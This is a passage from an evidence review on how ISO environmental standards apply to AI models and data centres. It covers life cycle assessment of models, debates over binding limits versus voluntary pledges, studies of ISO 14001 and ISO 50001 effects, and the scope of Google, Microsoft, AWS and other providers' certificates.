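Researchers who study the footprint of AI models tend to care more about ISO 14040 and ISO 14044, the standards for life cycle assessment, than about ISO 14001. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can properly evaluate a model's use of resources without a life cycle assessment. Developers who publish anything usually publish a figure for a single stage, such as the final training run, but they can shift resource use from one stage to another. For example, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, can do more computation per answer in place of some additional training. A figure for training alone would leave out that extra computation. An assessment would count it by adding up the resources used in chip manufacturing, experiments, training and use, then dividing the total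 by a stated quantity of service.

Some people would rather assess data centres than models, because data centres physically consume the electricity and water. Fernandez and colleagues reply that a model may run on many kinds of hardware over its life, so assessing the infrastructure does not give a developer or a customer the model's footprint. Others object that companies keep the necessary data secret. The researchers would start with representative averages and whatever companies have disclosed, and accept a range of possible results until better figures are available.

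ISO 14044 does not require anyone to carry out or publish an assessment, so the argument depends on getting developers to cooperate. Fernandez and colleagues want chipmakers to disclose embodied emissions, and developers to disclose how often people use their models and under what settings. They suggest putting this information in the documents released with a model, but also want public bodies to define the reporting, because companies may regard the figures as trade secrets. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) goes further towards compulsion, calling for outside verification to prevent greenwashing and raising the possibility of making access to public markets conditional on disclosure.

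*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should account for the AI services they buy, appeals to developers' self-interest instead. Outside benchmarks can overstate the energy needed for an answer by 4 to 20 times, because they miss the savings from serving many users at once. A developer that published real figures might therefore look better, and the white paper calls for auditable data "before inflated narratives harden into convention". Advocates of measurement disagree on whether the figures would embarrass the industry, but they agree that guessing is a poor basis for policy. As the Cornell energy researcher Fengqi You told Borenstein and McDermott (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, "We cannot manage environmental impacts effectively without reliable measurements and disclosure."

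A published number constrains a company only if somebody acts on it. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that customers could choose lighter models, much as shoppers use the Energy Star label to choose appliances. They also suggest that lawmakers could attach consequences to the number, as the US Congress did when it made federal incentives for hydrogen depend on life cycle emissions.

This view predicts that two teams assessing the same model with the same functional unit, boundaries and data will get similar answers. It also predicts that once those answers are public, customers will start asking about them and developers will start competing on them. If competent teams still disagreed by a factor of ten, the standards would not be precise enough for the job. If the teams agreed but nobody bought or built anything differently, the assessments would be good science but would do little to constrain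 AI infrastructure.

### Only binding rules constrain a fast-growing industry

Before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, campaign organisations published Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds* (2025), a statement calling for AI to be compatible with planetary boundaries. A hundred organisations joined the call, which had 15 demands, according to Green Web Foundation's *Within Bounds*. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* lists the headings, including "Bring computing within limits" and "Advance meaningful transparency". The signatories included ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups that works on technical standards, so at least some of those calling for limits are familiar with standards.

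The best argument for this view is competition. Suppose the owner of the campus sincerely wants to stay within a limit of 1,000 GWh a year. If demand for computing keeps rising, the owner must turn customers away to stay within it, and a rival without a limit will serve them. The owner loses revenue and the electricity gets used anyway. A rule that binds every company removes that problem. AI executives have reasoned the same way about safety. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries paused too.

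The bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would halt construction of AI data centres until national safeguards exist, including environmental ones. "We need serious public debate and democratic oversight," Sanders said. The House version would also stop existing sites from expanding, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Mitch Jones, policy director of the campaign group Food & Water Watch, calls for "a halt to the explosive growth" of the industry in the group's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026). The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

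Scholars who share the distrust of voluntary measures mostly ask for less than a moratorium. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) argues that Europe relies too much on voluntary provisions, under which "compliance is not guaranteed", and lacks concrete means of enforcement. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) examines the European Union's reporting scheme for data centres and looks for ways to demonstrate operators' energy savings. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) criticizes operators for not publishing the data needed to separate AI from other workloads. Without that data, a legislator would struggle to write a limit that applied to AI alone. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, also raises the idea of binding obligations for developers and operators, including disclosure.

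Disclosure and limits are different remedies, though campaigners often ask for both. A company that must report using 1,564 GWh a year does not have to use any less.

Supporters of binding rules would expect total energy and water use to keep rising wherever companies face only voluntary standards, and companies there to publish mainly the figures that make them look good. They would also expect operators to change their practices when a binding rule takes effect, in ways that operators elsewhere do not. Their case would weaken if companies disclosed as much and saved as much energy and water without legal pressure, or if a limit in one country pushed data centres to another with a dirtier grid. The moratorium bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated relocation, since the bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

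### No outside limit is needed

Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told Borenstein and McDermott that AI will solve "the energy usage issues that data centers face" and bring scientific advances that address climate change. He respects concerns about energy and water but thinks "the fears may be overblown".

Supporters of voluntary action rely on some mix of efficiency, clean power and savings elsewhere in the economy. Electricity is expensive, so operators and chipmakers keep finding ways to do more computing with less of it. Companies can also buy clean power, which lowers emissions even when electricity use does not fall. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* credits investment in AI with driving new transmission lines and clean generation. AI may also help other industries waste less. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, cites a study by the economist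 Nicholas Stern that predicts a resulting cut of 6 to 9% in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. If savings on that scale materialise and exceed what data centres emit, a cap on data centres could leave total emissions higher, which is the most serious challenge to the campaigners. Gore supports the voluntary case only in part, however, since he also considers carbon-free energy essential for data centres.

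Some operators make a more modest case. STT GDC's *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres Delivers on Responsible Scaling* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Bruno Lopez, on the tension between rising demand and "the finite nature of energy, water and land". He calls responsible growth "a commercial and operational imperative that shapes where we build". On this account, the company would already be under pressure to economise because of costs and scarce sites, though an ISO 14001 certificate might help it to organise the work and reassure customers.

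Governments have also supported voluntary action. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, Turkey and the ITU launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, under which companies and countries would run data centres on clean energy and be more open about their power use, water use and emissions. A signatory could also favour legislation, so signing is weak evidence that it opposes legal limits.

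Critics question when the promised savings will arrive and whether they will reduce total energy use. At the launch of the pledge, the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, warned that "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". According to a statement written at the end of the previous year's talks and posted on the Heinrich Böll Foundation's Brazilian website, AI "is not a techno-solution to the climate and ecological crisis". Fernandez and colleagues raise Jevons' paradox, in which a more efficient technology becomes cheaper to use and people then use so much more of it that total consumption rises. They add that Microsoft's chief executive has cited the paradox to reassure stakeholders that demand for AI will soar. The same effect is a problem for anyone relying on efficiency to hold down energy use.

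If voluntary action is enough, AI companies' total emissions should level off or fall while AI use keeps growing, in location-based as well as market-based figures. The savings elsewhere should also become measurable and large enough to offset the data centres' own emissions. Several years of rising totals despite better efficiency would count against this view, as would savings that remained forecasts.

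### Where the views part

The first point of disagreement is whether certification changes performance. ISO's case depends on the claim that it does. Boiral's case allows that it does in some companies and not in others. Advocates of legal limits can accept either answer, because a company's growth can outpace its yearly improvements.

A certificate can affect only the sites it covers, so it also matters whether certificates cover the sites where AI runs. Google Cloud's *ISO 14001* states that its certification "applies strictly to the facilities detailed" in the certificate. OVHcloud's *ISO 14001* describes a certification process that began with one French data centre in November 2023, added two more in January 2025, and had reached sites in Erith, Ozarow and Limburg by February 2026. If the certificates don't cover the newest AI campuses, the standard would have little effect on AI even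 if ISO is right about management.

A third dispute is over whether the methods can measure AI's environmental impact at all. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* states that no widely accepted method exists yet. In its worked example, the same $100,000 of AI services produces 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent when a company estimates from spending, and as little as 3.2 tonnes when it uses the provider's figures. Researchers who want developers to publish assessments need such estimates to agree more closely, and so would any legislator who wanted to set a limit per model instead of per building.

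People also disagree about whether emission rates or total emissions matter, and data alone will not settle this. STT GDC reports that its carbon intensity has fallen by 70.5% since 2021. Its total emissions would still have risen if the activity behind the measure had grown to more than 3.4 times its 2021 level (1 ÷ 0.295). An operator can reasonably call the lower rate an achievement, while a campaigner can reasonably answer that warming depends on total emissions. They would disagree less if the extra computing demonstrably replaced activities that emit more.

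Finally, people disagree about what law would add. Campaigners expect binding rules to succeed where voluntary ones fail, while opponents expect them to slow useful technology or push it abroad. Laws can also use the standards, for example by requiring an ISO 14001 certificate for a permit or by requiring an assessment under ISO 14044.

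## Whether certified organisations pollute less

Researchers have tested the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution since the early 2000s, nearly always in factories, and their results conflict. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that used measured quantities, such as kilograms of toxic emissions. Certified plants or companies did better in eight of these studies, there was no significant difference in six, and the results were mixed in two. No study on the list is about data centres.

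That tally gives a comparison of 72 plants the same weight as one of nearly 8,000. Four of the six studies that found no difference compared averages without adjusting for size or industry, in samples of 72 to 126. Samples that small could detect only a large effect. But journals tend to prefer positive results, which may have inflated the count of eight positive studies.

The list leaves out surveys that ask managers whether their own plant has improved. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* cites a 2018 systematic review by Boiral and colleagues for the point that most research on the standard consists of such questionnaires, usually from one country at one moment. Managers may want to make themselves look good, and few of the surveys dealt with that risk. Université Laval acknowledged in 2015 that most studies had found positive effects, but it was probably relying largely on what managers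 said about their own work.

### Two studies of American factories

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested whether certified facilities obey the law more reliably by comparing 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which held ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the rest, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for the kinds of facility that seek certificates, they estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

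Most of that estimate comes from the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, given its size, inspections, past compliance and other characteristics. They then estimated its compliance, allowing for unmeasured factors that might affect both. As an instrument, meaning something that makes a facility more likely to certify but has no other effect on its compliance, they used its air emissions in 1995 and 1996, on the grounds that American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. This choice is debatable, since a plant with higher emissions may have more equipment to maintain. The result holds without the instrument, but the adjustment then depends on an assumption about how the unmeasured factors are distributed.

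The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 4 to 52 days. Some facilities probably earned their certificates partway through 2000 or 2001, so the count includes months before certification. A second paper by Potoski and Prakash, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, came to a less favourable conclusion about certificates, though not about management systems. They followed 7,899 American factories from 1995 to 2001, predicted each factory's toxic waste from its industry and number of employees, and scored it on how far its actual waste was above or below the prediction. Unlike most studies, theirs distinguished having an environmental management system from holding a certificate for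 it. Factories with a working system improved in the following year, but certification itself brought no significant improvement.

The distinction between having a system and having it certified matters because, according to *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020), the vast majority of facilities that adopt such a system, or parts of one, never have an outside body certify it. The distinction also partly reconciles the two sets of results. King and colleagues point out that Potoski and Prakash did not separate the system from the certificate, so the improvement they found could come from the system. The certificate deserves some of the credit if a factory built its system in order to be certified, but if the factory already had the system, the certificate only showed outsiders that it existed.

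King and colleagues warn that most of the certificates were too recent for an effect to show. Their evidence that a factory had a working system is also indirect. They counted a factory as having one if it reported changing its production process because of, for example, an internal pollution audit or a formal scheme for staff suggestions. They think this makes their finding conservative, because it misses factories whose systems had not led to a reported change. But a factory that had just made such a change might well have polluted less the next year even without a system.

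### Which factories seek a certificate

The main difficulty in all this research is that companies choose whether to certify. Suppose the invented campus appoints a new director who, in the same year, orders better chillers and applies for an ISO 14001 certificate. The following year, its PUE falls because of the chillers. A researcher who compares the campus with uncertified sites, or with its own past, will wrongly attribute the improvement to the certificate.

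In one of the two American studies, King and colleagues found that factories with more waste than their industry peers were more likely to certify. In the other, Potoski and Prakash found that facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time were nearly twice as likely to certify as those that had always complied or never had (1.8% against 1%). If dirtier plants seek certificates, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants will make the standard look worse than it is. The more common worry is that cleaner firms are more likely to certify, which would make the standard look better than it is.

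King and colleagues explain the pattern by how little some buyers could observe. Factories were more likely to certify when their buyers were far away or abroad, and so less able to check on them. A certificate showed those buyers that the factory had a management system. To signal that the factory was also cleaner than its rivals, it would have to work like a college diploma in the economist Michael Spence's model, which identifies able workers only because less able ones find it too hard to get. ISO 14001 doesn't work this way for large companies. Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost of setting up and auditing a system at $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the campus would spend about $105 million a year on electricity, so the cost of a certificate would not deter even a careless owner.

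One way researchers deal with self-selection is to match each certified plant with an uncertified one that looked similar beforehand, then compare how the two changed. *Impact of ISO 14000 on Energy Intensity of Manufacturing Plants in India* (Goldar and Goldar, 2024) used this method on plant data for 2008 to 2017 and found that certification tended to reduce energy use per unit of output, especially in lower-technology industries. Matching accounts for differences that appear in the data, such as size, and comparing changes accounts for differences that stay constant. Neither accounts for a change that is missing from the data and coincides with certification, such as the arrival of a new director.

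An instrumental variable could help, but good ones are rare. Two Korean studies on the list used certification to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, reasoning that a company certified to one ISO standard will find the next one easier. This instrument is valid only if quality management has no effect of its own on emissions or energy use. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* gives some reason to doubt this, as it finds that companies with more sites certified for quality management emit more greenhouse gas per unit of energy.

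Randomly assigning companies to certification would be the cleanest way to test whether it reduces pollution. Tsinghua University's *Research on Enhancing Energy Efficiency and Management Practices in Manufacturing* (2025) describes a randomised experiment on energy audits and management practices at dozens of Chinese manufacturers. The experiment did not cover certification, but a similar design could if enough companies agreed to wait for it.

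### Carbon and energy

Half of the 16 listed studies measured toxic chemicals, which are a minor part of a data centre's impact. Seven are closer to the subject. Testa and colleagues (2014), Prasad and Mishra (2017), Arocena and colleagues (2021) and Sam and Song (2022) measured carbon dioxide. Zobel (2016), Haider and Mishra (2021) and Jeong and Lee (2022) measured energy. The table follows the summaries in *Greener standards, cleaner production?*

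| Study | Sample | Measure | Result for certified plants or companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testa and colleagues | 229 highly polluting Italian plants, 2007–2010 | Change in carbon dioxide emissions | Better |
| Prasad and Mishra | 76 Indian iron and steel firms, 2006–2012 | Carbon dioxide per unit of assets | Better |
| Arocena and colleagues | 583 multinationals, 2009–2018 | Carbon dioxide per unit of revenue | Better as more sites were certified |
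| Sam and Song | 367 South Korean manufacturers, 2011–2014 | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Better |
| Zobel | 116 Swedish manufacturers | Change in energy use | No significant difference |
| Haider and Mishra | 82 Indian iron and steel firms, 2003–2017 | Efficiency of spending on energy | No significant difference |
| Jeong and Lee | 2,690 South Korean plants, 2001–2014 | Output per unit of energy | Worse |

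The results favour the standard in all four carbon studies but in none of the three energy studies. With so few studies this could be chance, but Jeong and Lee offer an explanation for their own result. Certified plants installed more pollution-control equipment, which used energy, so their energy efficiency got worse while their air and water pollution fell. A data centre that switches to dry cooling can face a similar trade-off.

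*Greener standards, cleaner production?* covers 512 multinationals from 2013 to 2022 and measures certification as the share of a company's sites that hold an ISO 14001 certificate. By its main estimate, a company that went from having no certified sites to having all its sites certified would use about 16% less energy per unit of sales in the same year and emit about 13% less greenhouse gas per unit of energy. The share of its energy from renewable sources would rise by about 5.5 percentage points. Emissions per unit of fossil energy did not change significantly, so the drop in emissions per unit of energy seems to come from using more renewables, not cleaner fuels.

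These figures depend heavily on the statistical model. A simpler model, which compares each company with itself over time, gives a reduction in energy intensity of about 2% on the same data, too small to distinguish from zero. The main model adds the previous year's energy intensity, because companies change their equipment slowly, and uses companies' own earlier figures as instruments. This is a reasonable choice, which the paper justifies on technical grounds. But the model cannot rule out unmeasured changes that lead a company both to certify and to save energy, so the paper claims only an association.

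The long-run estimate is too large to take literally. The model implies that about 97% of a company's energy intensity (in logarithms) carries over from one year to the next, so the long-run effect is 29 times the first-year effect. Full certification would then eventually cut energy use per unit of sales by more than 99%.

The sample excludes service companies, and therefore cloud providers, but it includes makers of computers and electronic products, which account for about a tenth of the observations. On average, 69% of their sites were certified, compared with 51% for the whole sample. The paper does not estimate the effect separately for these manufacturers because the sample is too small to divide by industry. An older study it lists, Russo (2009), followed 242 American electronics plants from 1996 to 2001. Certified plants had lower toxic emissions, and the longer they had operated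 under ISO 14001, the lower their emissions were.

### Certificates for show, and the auditors who grant them

An average effect near zero can hide a difference between companies that use the standard seriously and those that do not. Aravind and Christmann studied this possibility in 2011 at 72 American facilities and found no significant difference in toxic emissions between certified and uncertified plants. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* also cites their work for the argument that plants get the environmental benefits if they build the standard into daily operations, but not if they certify for show. This fits Boiral's account of ceremonial behaviour, although 72 facilities is a small sample to generalise from.

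King and colleagues found that certified factories were more likely than others to have a working management system. But suppliers to the car industry, whose customers had said they would favour certified factories, were much more likely to hold a certificate and no more likely to have a system. Pressure from customers seems to have produced certificates more reliably than environmental management. Data-centre operators whose corporate customers ask for ISO 14001 are in a similar position.

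Auditors could refuse to certify a company that follows the procedures only for show, but they have little incentive to do so. The company chooses and pays its certification body, and can move to a more lenient one. Auditors check only samples, so they can miss a weak system, and because their reports are confidential, outsiders rarely learn of a failure. Potoski and Prakash added that ISO 14001 seemed to have no way to punish members that fell short, beyond the yearly audit.

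The accreditation system partly addresses the conflict of interest created by clients paying their certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, bars a certifier from advising a client on the management system it audits. It also requires the certifier to suspend a certificate if the client's system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, partly by watching their auditors at work. In Potoski and Prakash's interviews, factory managers and regulators said repeatedly that the outside audit guarded against deliberate shirking. European Accreditation's finding about one-year certificates showed that certifiers were being checked, but also that the commercial pressure on them was real.

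In Potoski and Prakash's data, certified facilities were out of compliance with air-pollution rules 11.4% of the time, or about six weeks a year on average. These breaches were not trivial, since regulators usually reach such a finding only after a formal warning and several further steps. A narrow certificate scope is unlikely to excuse them, because certificates in this period generally applied to individual facilities and most presumably covered the plant that broke the rules. Some of the breaches will have come before certification, but the comparison with uncertified plants leaves little doubt that many facilities broke the rules while certified.

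### ISO 50001 and the figure of 10% to 30%

ISO 50001 should have a clearer effect on energy use, because a company must demonstrate better energy performance to meet it. Wang and Pan (2025), in *Does ISO 50001 adoption reduce manufacturing energy intensity?*, linked a list of all Chinese organisations certified from 2011 to 2021 to data on manufacturers for 2007 to 2016. They matched certified firms with similar uncertified ones and compared how their energy intensity changed. It fell by about 26% in the certified firms, mainly because they bought more efficient equipment and could borrow more cheaply. The firms did not shift to cleaner energy sources.

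This is a large effect, and even with matching, the certified firms may have been planning to modernise anyway. But there is a plausible reason for some of the effect to be real. *Deeper and persistent energy savings and carbon dioxide reductions* (2023), also about manufacturing, argues that companies typically save energy one project at a time and lack the kind of system that ISO 50001 provides for keeping the savings.

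For data centres, the figure in circulation comes from a review of ISO 50001 in the AI industry. Pagulayan and Calderon (2026), in *Baseline, Benefits, Barriers, and Beyond*, state that certified organisations worldwide have cut their energy use by 10% to 30% on average within five years. They cite three sources:

- a vendor's web page whose title promises data centres a 20% cut in energy costs
- Wang and Pan's study of Chinese manufacturers
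- a case study of government buildings used by the Saudi standards authority

A worldwide average cannot come from these. Only the first concerns data centres, and it is marketing.

The claim also seems to have been written before its references were chosen. The March 2026 preprint of *Baseline, Benefits, Barriers, and Beyond* contains the same sentence but supports it with a paper on liquid cooling and a 2012 paper on how data centres can adjust their electricity use to help the grid. ISO first published ISO 50001 in 2011, so a 2012 paper could not report results from five years after certification. The upper figure may come from an estimate by the Clean Energy Ministerial, a forum of governments, of the most that energy management systems could save, rather than the average that companies have achieved. Natural Resources Canada's *ISO 50001 energy management systems standard* quotes the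 forum as saying that these systems have the "potential to save up to 30%" of industry's energy use.

Other figures in the review are no more reliable. Pagulayan and Calderon give savings of 5% to 10% for conventional data centres, citing a paper on thermal power plants and a general case study. They also calculate that a site using 500 GWh a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would save about $50 million from a 12% improvement. But $50 million is the site's whole electricity bill, so a 12% improvement would save $6 million. They acknowledge that the trends in their review do not establish cause and effect.

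An efficient data centre has little overhead to cut, which limits what the standard could save there. At the invented campus, with its PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overhead take about 175 of the 1,050 GWh. Eliminating all of that would reduce electricity use by 17%, so a 30% cut would have to come partly from the computing equipment, through more efficient chips or less computing. An ordinary site has more room to save. Pagulayan and Calderon give the industry's average PUE as 1.56. A 30% saving at that level, all from overhead, would lower the PUE to about 1.09, which is theoretically possible but would be exceptional.

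The few accounts from computing sites have no comparison group. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory* describes the ISO 50001 certification of an American laboratory that houses a supercomputing centre, and quotes the outside auditor calling its documentation "among the best in class". Google has certified its own data centres in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and TechTarget's *Use ISO 50001:2018 as a guide for green data centers* credits the standard with lowering the company's overhead costs, but Google had strong financial reasons to cut them anyway.

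### How far the findings apply to AI operators

The findings on legal compliance probably apply best to AI infrastructure. An AI campus that runs gas turbines as its main power supply can fall under the same American air-pollution rules as the factories that Potoski and Prakash studied. It has to track permits, maintain equipment and keep records, and a management system could plausibly help it avoid breaches caused by ignorance or carelessness. The studies of electronics plants are relevant to the companies that make chips and servers, although Russo's data are 25 years old.

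It is much less clear that ISO 14001 would reduce a data centre's electricity use. In India the savings came mostly in lower-technology industries, where plants may have paid little attention to energy before. Operators of large data centres already watch their electricity use closely, and most of the electricity goes into computing, which the people who run the management system may not control. The finding that certified multinationals use more renewable energy is more encouraging, but large technology companies have other reasons to buy clean power, including public pledges, and it would be hard to tell how much of it is due to certification.

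*Greener standards, cleaner production?* suggests that large listed companies are better placed than small ones to implement the standard seriously, because they can afford the staff and equipment. The operators' size therefore counts in their favour. However, the paper's main energy measure is energy per unit of sales, so an AI company whose revenue grew faster than its electricity use would improve on that measure without changing how it ran its sites.

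A direct test would need figures for electricity, water and computing load at individual data centres before and after certification, and the same figures for sites not yet certified. OVHcloud's programme would suit such a study because the company certified its sites in stages, so researchers could compare the early sites with those not yet certified. OVHcloud chose the order, so some self-selection would remain, but the sites would have the same owner and customers and much the same equipment.

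## Whether the certificates cover the buildings where AI runs

Many of the large cloud companies' data centres in Europe are covered by ISO 14001, according to published certificates or the companies' own statements that certificates exist. There is much less evidence of coverage in the United States, where many of the largest AI campuses are located. A certificate that lists a building can still exclude its construction or the servers inside it.

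### Google, from 2012 to 2025

In 2012 Kava announced that all six data centres Google owned and ran in the United States had certificates: The Dalles in Oregon, Council Bluffs in Iowa, Mayes County in Oklahoma, Lenoir in North Carolina, Moncks Corner in South Carolina and Douglas County in Georgia. Google's *Keeping our data centers green and our employees safe* (2013) reported certificates for its sites in Belgium, Finland and Ireland, which completed the company's American and European fleet at the time. It also describes practical improvements. Staff in Belgium put screens around the cooling towers to keep dust out, and other sites copied them. In Ireland, heat from the server rooms replaced gas heaters in the offices.

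EY CertifyPoint (2024), the certification arm of the accountancy firm EY, issued Google's present certificate on 30 May 2024 for Dublin and Eemshaven in the Netherlands. The certificate excludes design and construction, "server operations", Google's logistics organisation, and canteens. It does not define server operations. If the phrase means running the servers, the certificate leaves out the equipment that uses most of a data centre's electricity. The phrase may mean only installing and repairing the machines.

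In July 2025 EY CertifyPoint (2025) reissued the certificate, adding sites in Fredericia, Denmark; Ghlin, Belgium; and Hamina, Finland, and removing three of the four exclusions. The scope now includes "providing IT services", logistics, and the work of contractors on the campus, from technical maintenance to catering. It also covers some upgrades to existing buildings but still excludes design and construction. This version is valid until 30 May 2027 and appears to be the latest.

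The status of the American certification is unclear. Google Cloud labels its ISO 14001 page "EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) and mentions no American sites on it. Google may have let that certification lapse, or kept it without advertising it.

Because its auditors work from samples, EY CertifyPoint states on the certificates it issued to Google that they are not intended to give "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. Citing them as evidence that Google's data centres use little energy or water therefore contradicts the issuer's disclaimer.

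Google's ISO 50001 energy certificate has a broader scope. EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued it in January 2026 for the same five sites plus two in Frankfurt and one in Quilicura, Chile. It covers the selection of new sites, power purchase agreements, and the design and procurement of equipment for the server floor, but not construction. It expired on 1 November 2026, so Google will have needed to renew it.

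### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft also holds an ISO 14001 certificate, but its *Environmental management system* presents it as belonging to the Windows and Devices business unit. DNV's *Management System Certificate* (2026), valid from 31 January 2026 to 30 January 2029, covers the sourcing, manufacturing, packaging and supply chain of Microsoft's devices and the design of its Surface computers. It also covers facilities and waste management at offices in Dublin and Munich. The only other address listed is the company's headquarters in Redmond, and none of the sites is a data centre. DNV's previous certificate, for 2023 to 2026, described the scope in much the same words.

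For data centres, Microsoft has used the energy management standard, ISO 50001, instead. Certification Europe (2023) certified 11 buildings on the Grange Castle campus near Dublin to that standard, on a certificate valid until 6 May 2026. Microsoft does not appear to have published an ISO 14001 certificate for any data centre, though it may hold one and show it only to customers. Microsoft does have ISO 14001 certification, but the public evidence shows it only for laptops and offices.

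Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has much broader coverage. AWS's *ISO 14001:2015* says the certificate applies to "a defined scope and locations" and refers readers to the certificate for the regions, which are groups of data centres that customers select by name, such as Frankfurt or Stockholm. AWS's *Ireland Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) says all the data centres AWS operates in the country are certified to both ISO 14001 and ISO 50001. Its *Germany Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) and *Spain Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) make the same claim for those countries.

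AWS's equivalent documents for three other countries, the *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026), *Italy Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) and *Sweden Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026), mention neither ISO 14001 nor ISO 50001. This is weak evidence that the data centres there lack ISO 14001 certificates, because the fact sheets also leave out certification the sites did hold. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* reports that all its data centres in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had ISO 50001 certification in 2025.

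The fact sheets also show differences in performance among certified sites that customers could not learn from the certificates alone. In 2025 the average PUE was 1.06 in Spain, 1.10 in Ireland and 1.24 in Frankfurt. In Stockholm, where AWS mentions no certificate, it was 1.09. Frankfurt's PUE had improved from 1.35 the year before, but its water use rose from 0.01 to 0.17 litres per kilowatt-hour.

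### Co-location providers, AI specialists and Meta

Many companies install their servers in buildings that belong to a co-location provider, which supplies the space, power and cooling. *Environmental Stewardship*, from the provider Equinix, reports that all of the company's sites in Europe, the Middle East and Africa have ISO 14001 certification, and that sites in Korea and Hong Kong gained it in 2024. Equinix planned to extend certification in Latin America, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region. The document does not mention ISO 14001 for the United States, although Equinix's operational sites in the Americas, apart from new acquisitions, hold ISO 50001 certificates.

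Digital Realty, another large provider, runs certified management systems at its campus in Crawley, south of London. The certification body NQA audits them, according to the *Crawley Campus Data Centre Environmental Management System Summary* (2024). Smaller operators often hold certificates for a single country or site. Leaseweb (2026), a cloud provider, announced a certificate for its operations in the Netherlands, and NQA (2025) reissued one to the British arm of Green Mountain for its data centres in Romford, east of London.

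CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, does not appear to have published an ISO 14001 certificate. A CoreWeave job advertisement, *Sustainability Risk & Reporting, Senior Associate*, listed "ISO 14001 alignment" among the duties. Alignment is a weaker claim than certification because a company can make it without an outside auditor's approval.

Meta does not appear to have published a certificate either. Meta's *Data Centers* reports that all the data centres the company owns are rated Gold or higher under LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. LEED can reward choices made during design and construction, which Google's ISO 14001 certificate does not cover, but a LEED rating does not certify a company's environmental management system.

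| Holder | Sites | Activities | Exclusions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Six in the US; Belgium, Finland and Ireland from 2013 | Not specified in the announcements | Not specified | Kava, 2012; Google, 2013 |
| Google | Dublin, Eemshaven | Data-centre operations | Design and construction, server operations, logistics, canteens | EY CertifyPoint, May 2024 |
| Google | Dublin, Eemshaven, Fredericia, Ghlin, Hamina | Running and maintaining data centres, contractors' services, some upgrades | Design and construction | EY CertifyPoint, July 2025 |
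| Microsoft | Redmond headquarters; offices in Dublin and Munich | Devices business; office facilities and waste | None listed, but no data centre in scope | DNV, January 2026 |
| AWS | All AWS-operated data centres in Ireland, Germany and Spain; other regions unclear | Not specified in the fact sheets | Not specified | AWS, 2026 |
| Equinix | Europe, Middle East and Africa; Korea and Hong Kong | Managing co-location facilities | Not specified | Equinix, for 2024 |
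| Digital Realty | Crawley campus | Site operations | Not specified | *Crawley Campus Data Centre Environmental Management System Summary*, October 2024 |
| Green Mountain UK | Romford | Design, construction, commissioning, security, maintenance and management | None listed | NQA, valid until September 2025 |
| Leaseweb | Netherlands | Operations | Not specified | Leaseweb, February 2026 |
| Meta | No public certificate apparent | – | – | – |
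| CoreWeave | No public certificate apparent | – | – | – |

The table omits some companies that run or rent large AI sites, including Oracle, Crusoe, Nebius and xAI. The only way to find out whether their sites are covered is to ask each company for its certificate and read the scope.

### What falls outside a scope

Design and construction determine much of what an operator can achieve later. At the hypothetical campus, the company would choose between evaporative and dry cooling, size the generators, and pour the concrete before the first server arrived. Under a scope like Google's, the auditor would examine none of that, only how well the company ran the finished building. Google may manage its building sites carefully, but the audit for this certificate did not cover that work.

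The standard does not require a company to leave construction out. Green Mountain's certificate covers design, construction, commissioning and day-to-day management. Lloyd's Register's *Certificate of Approval* (2021) for Equinix's European sites, which ran until the end of 2023, included the design of facilities management. Google's energy certificate shows that the company can submit decisions about new sites and server equipment to an auditor when it chooses to.

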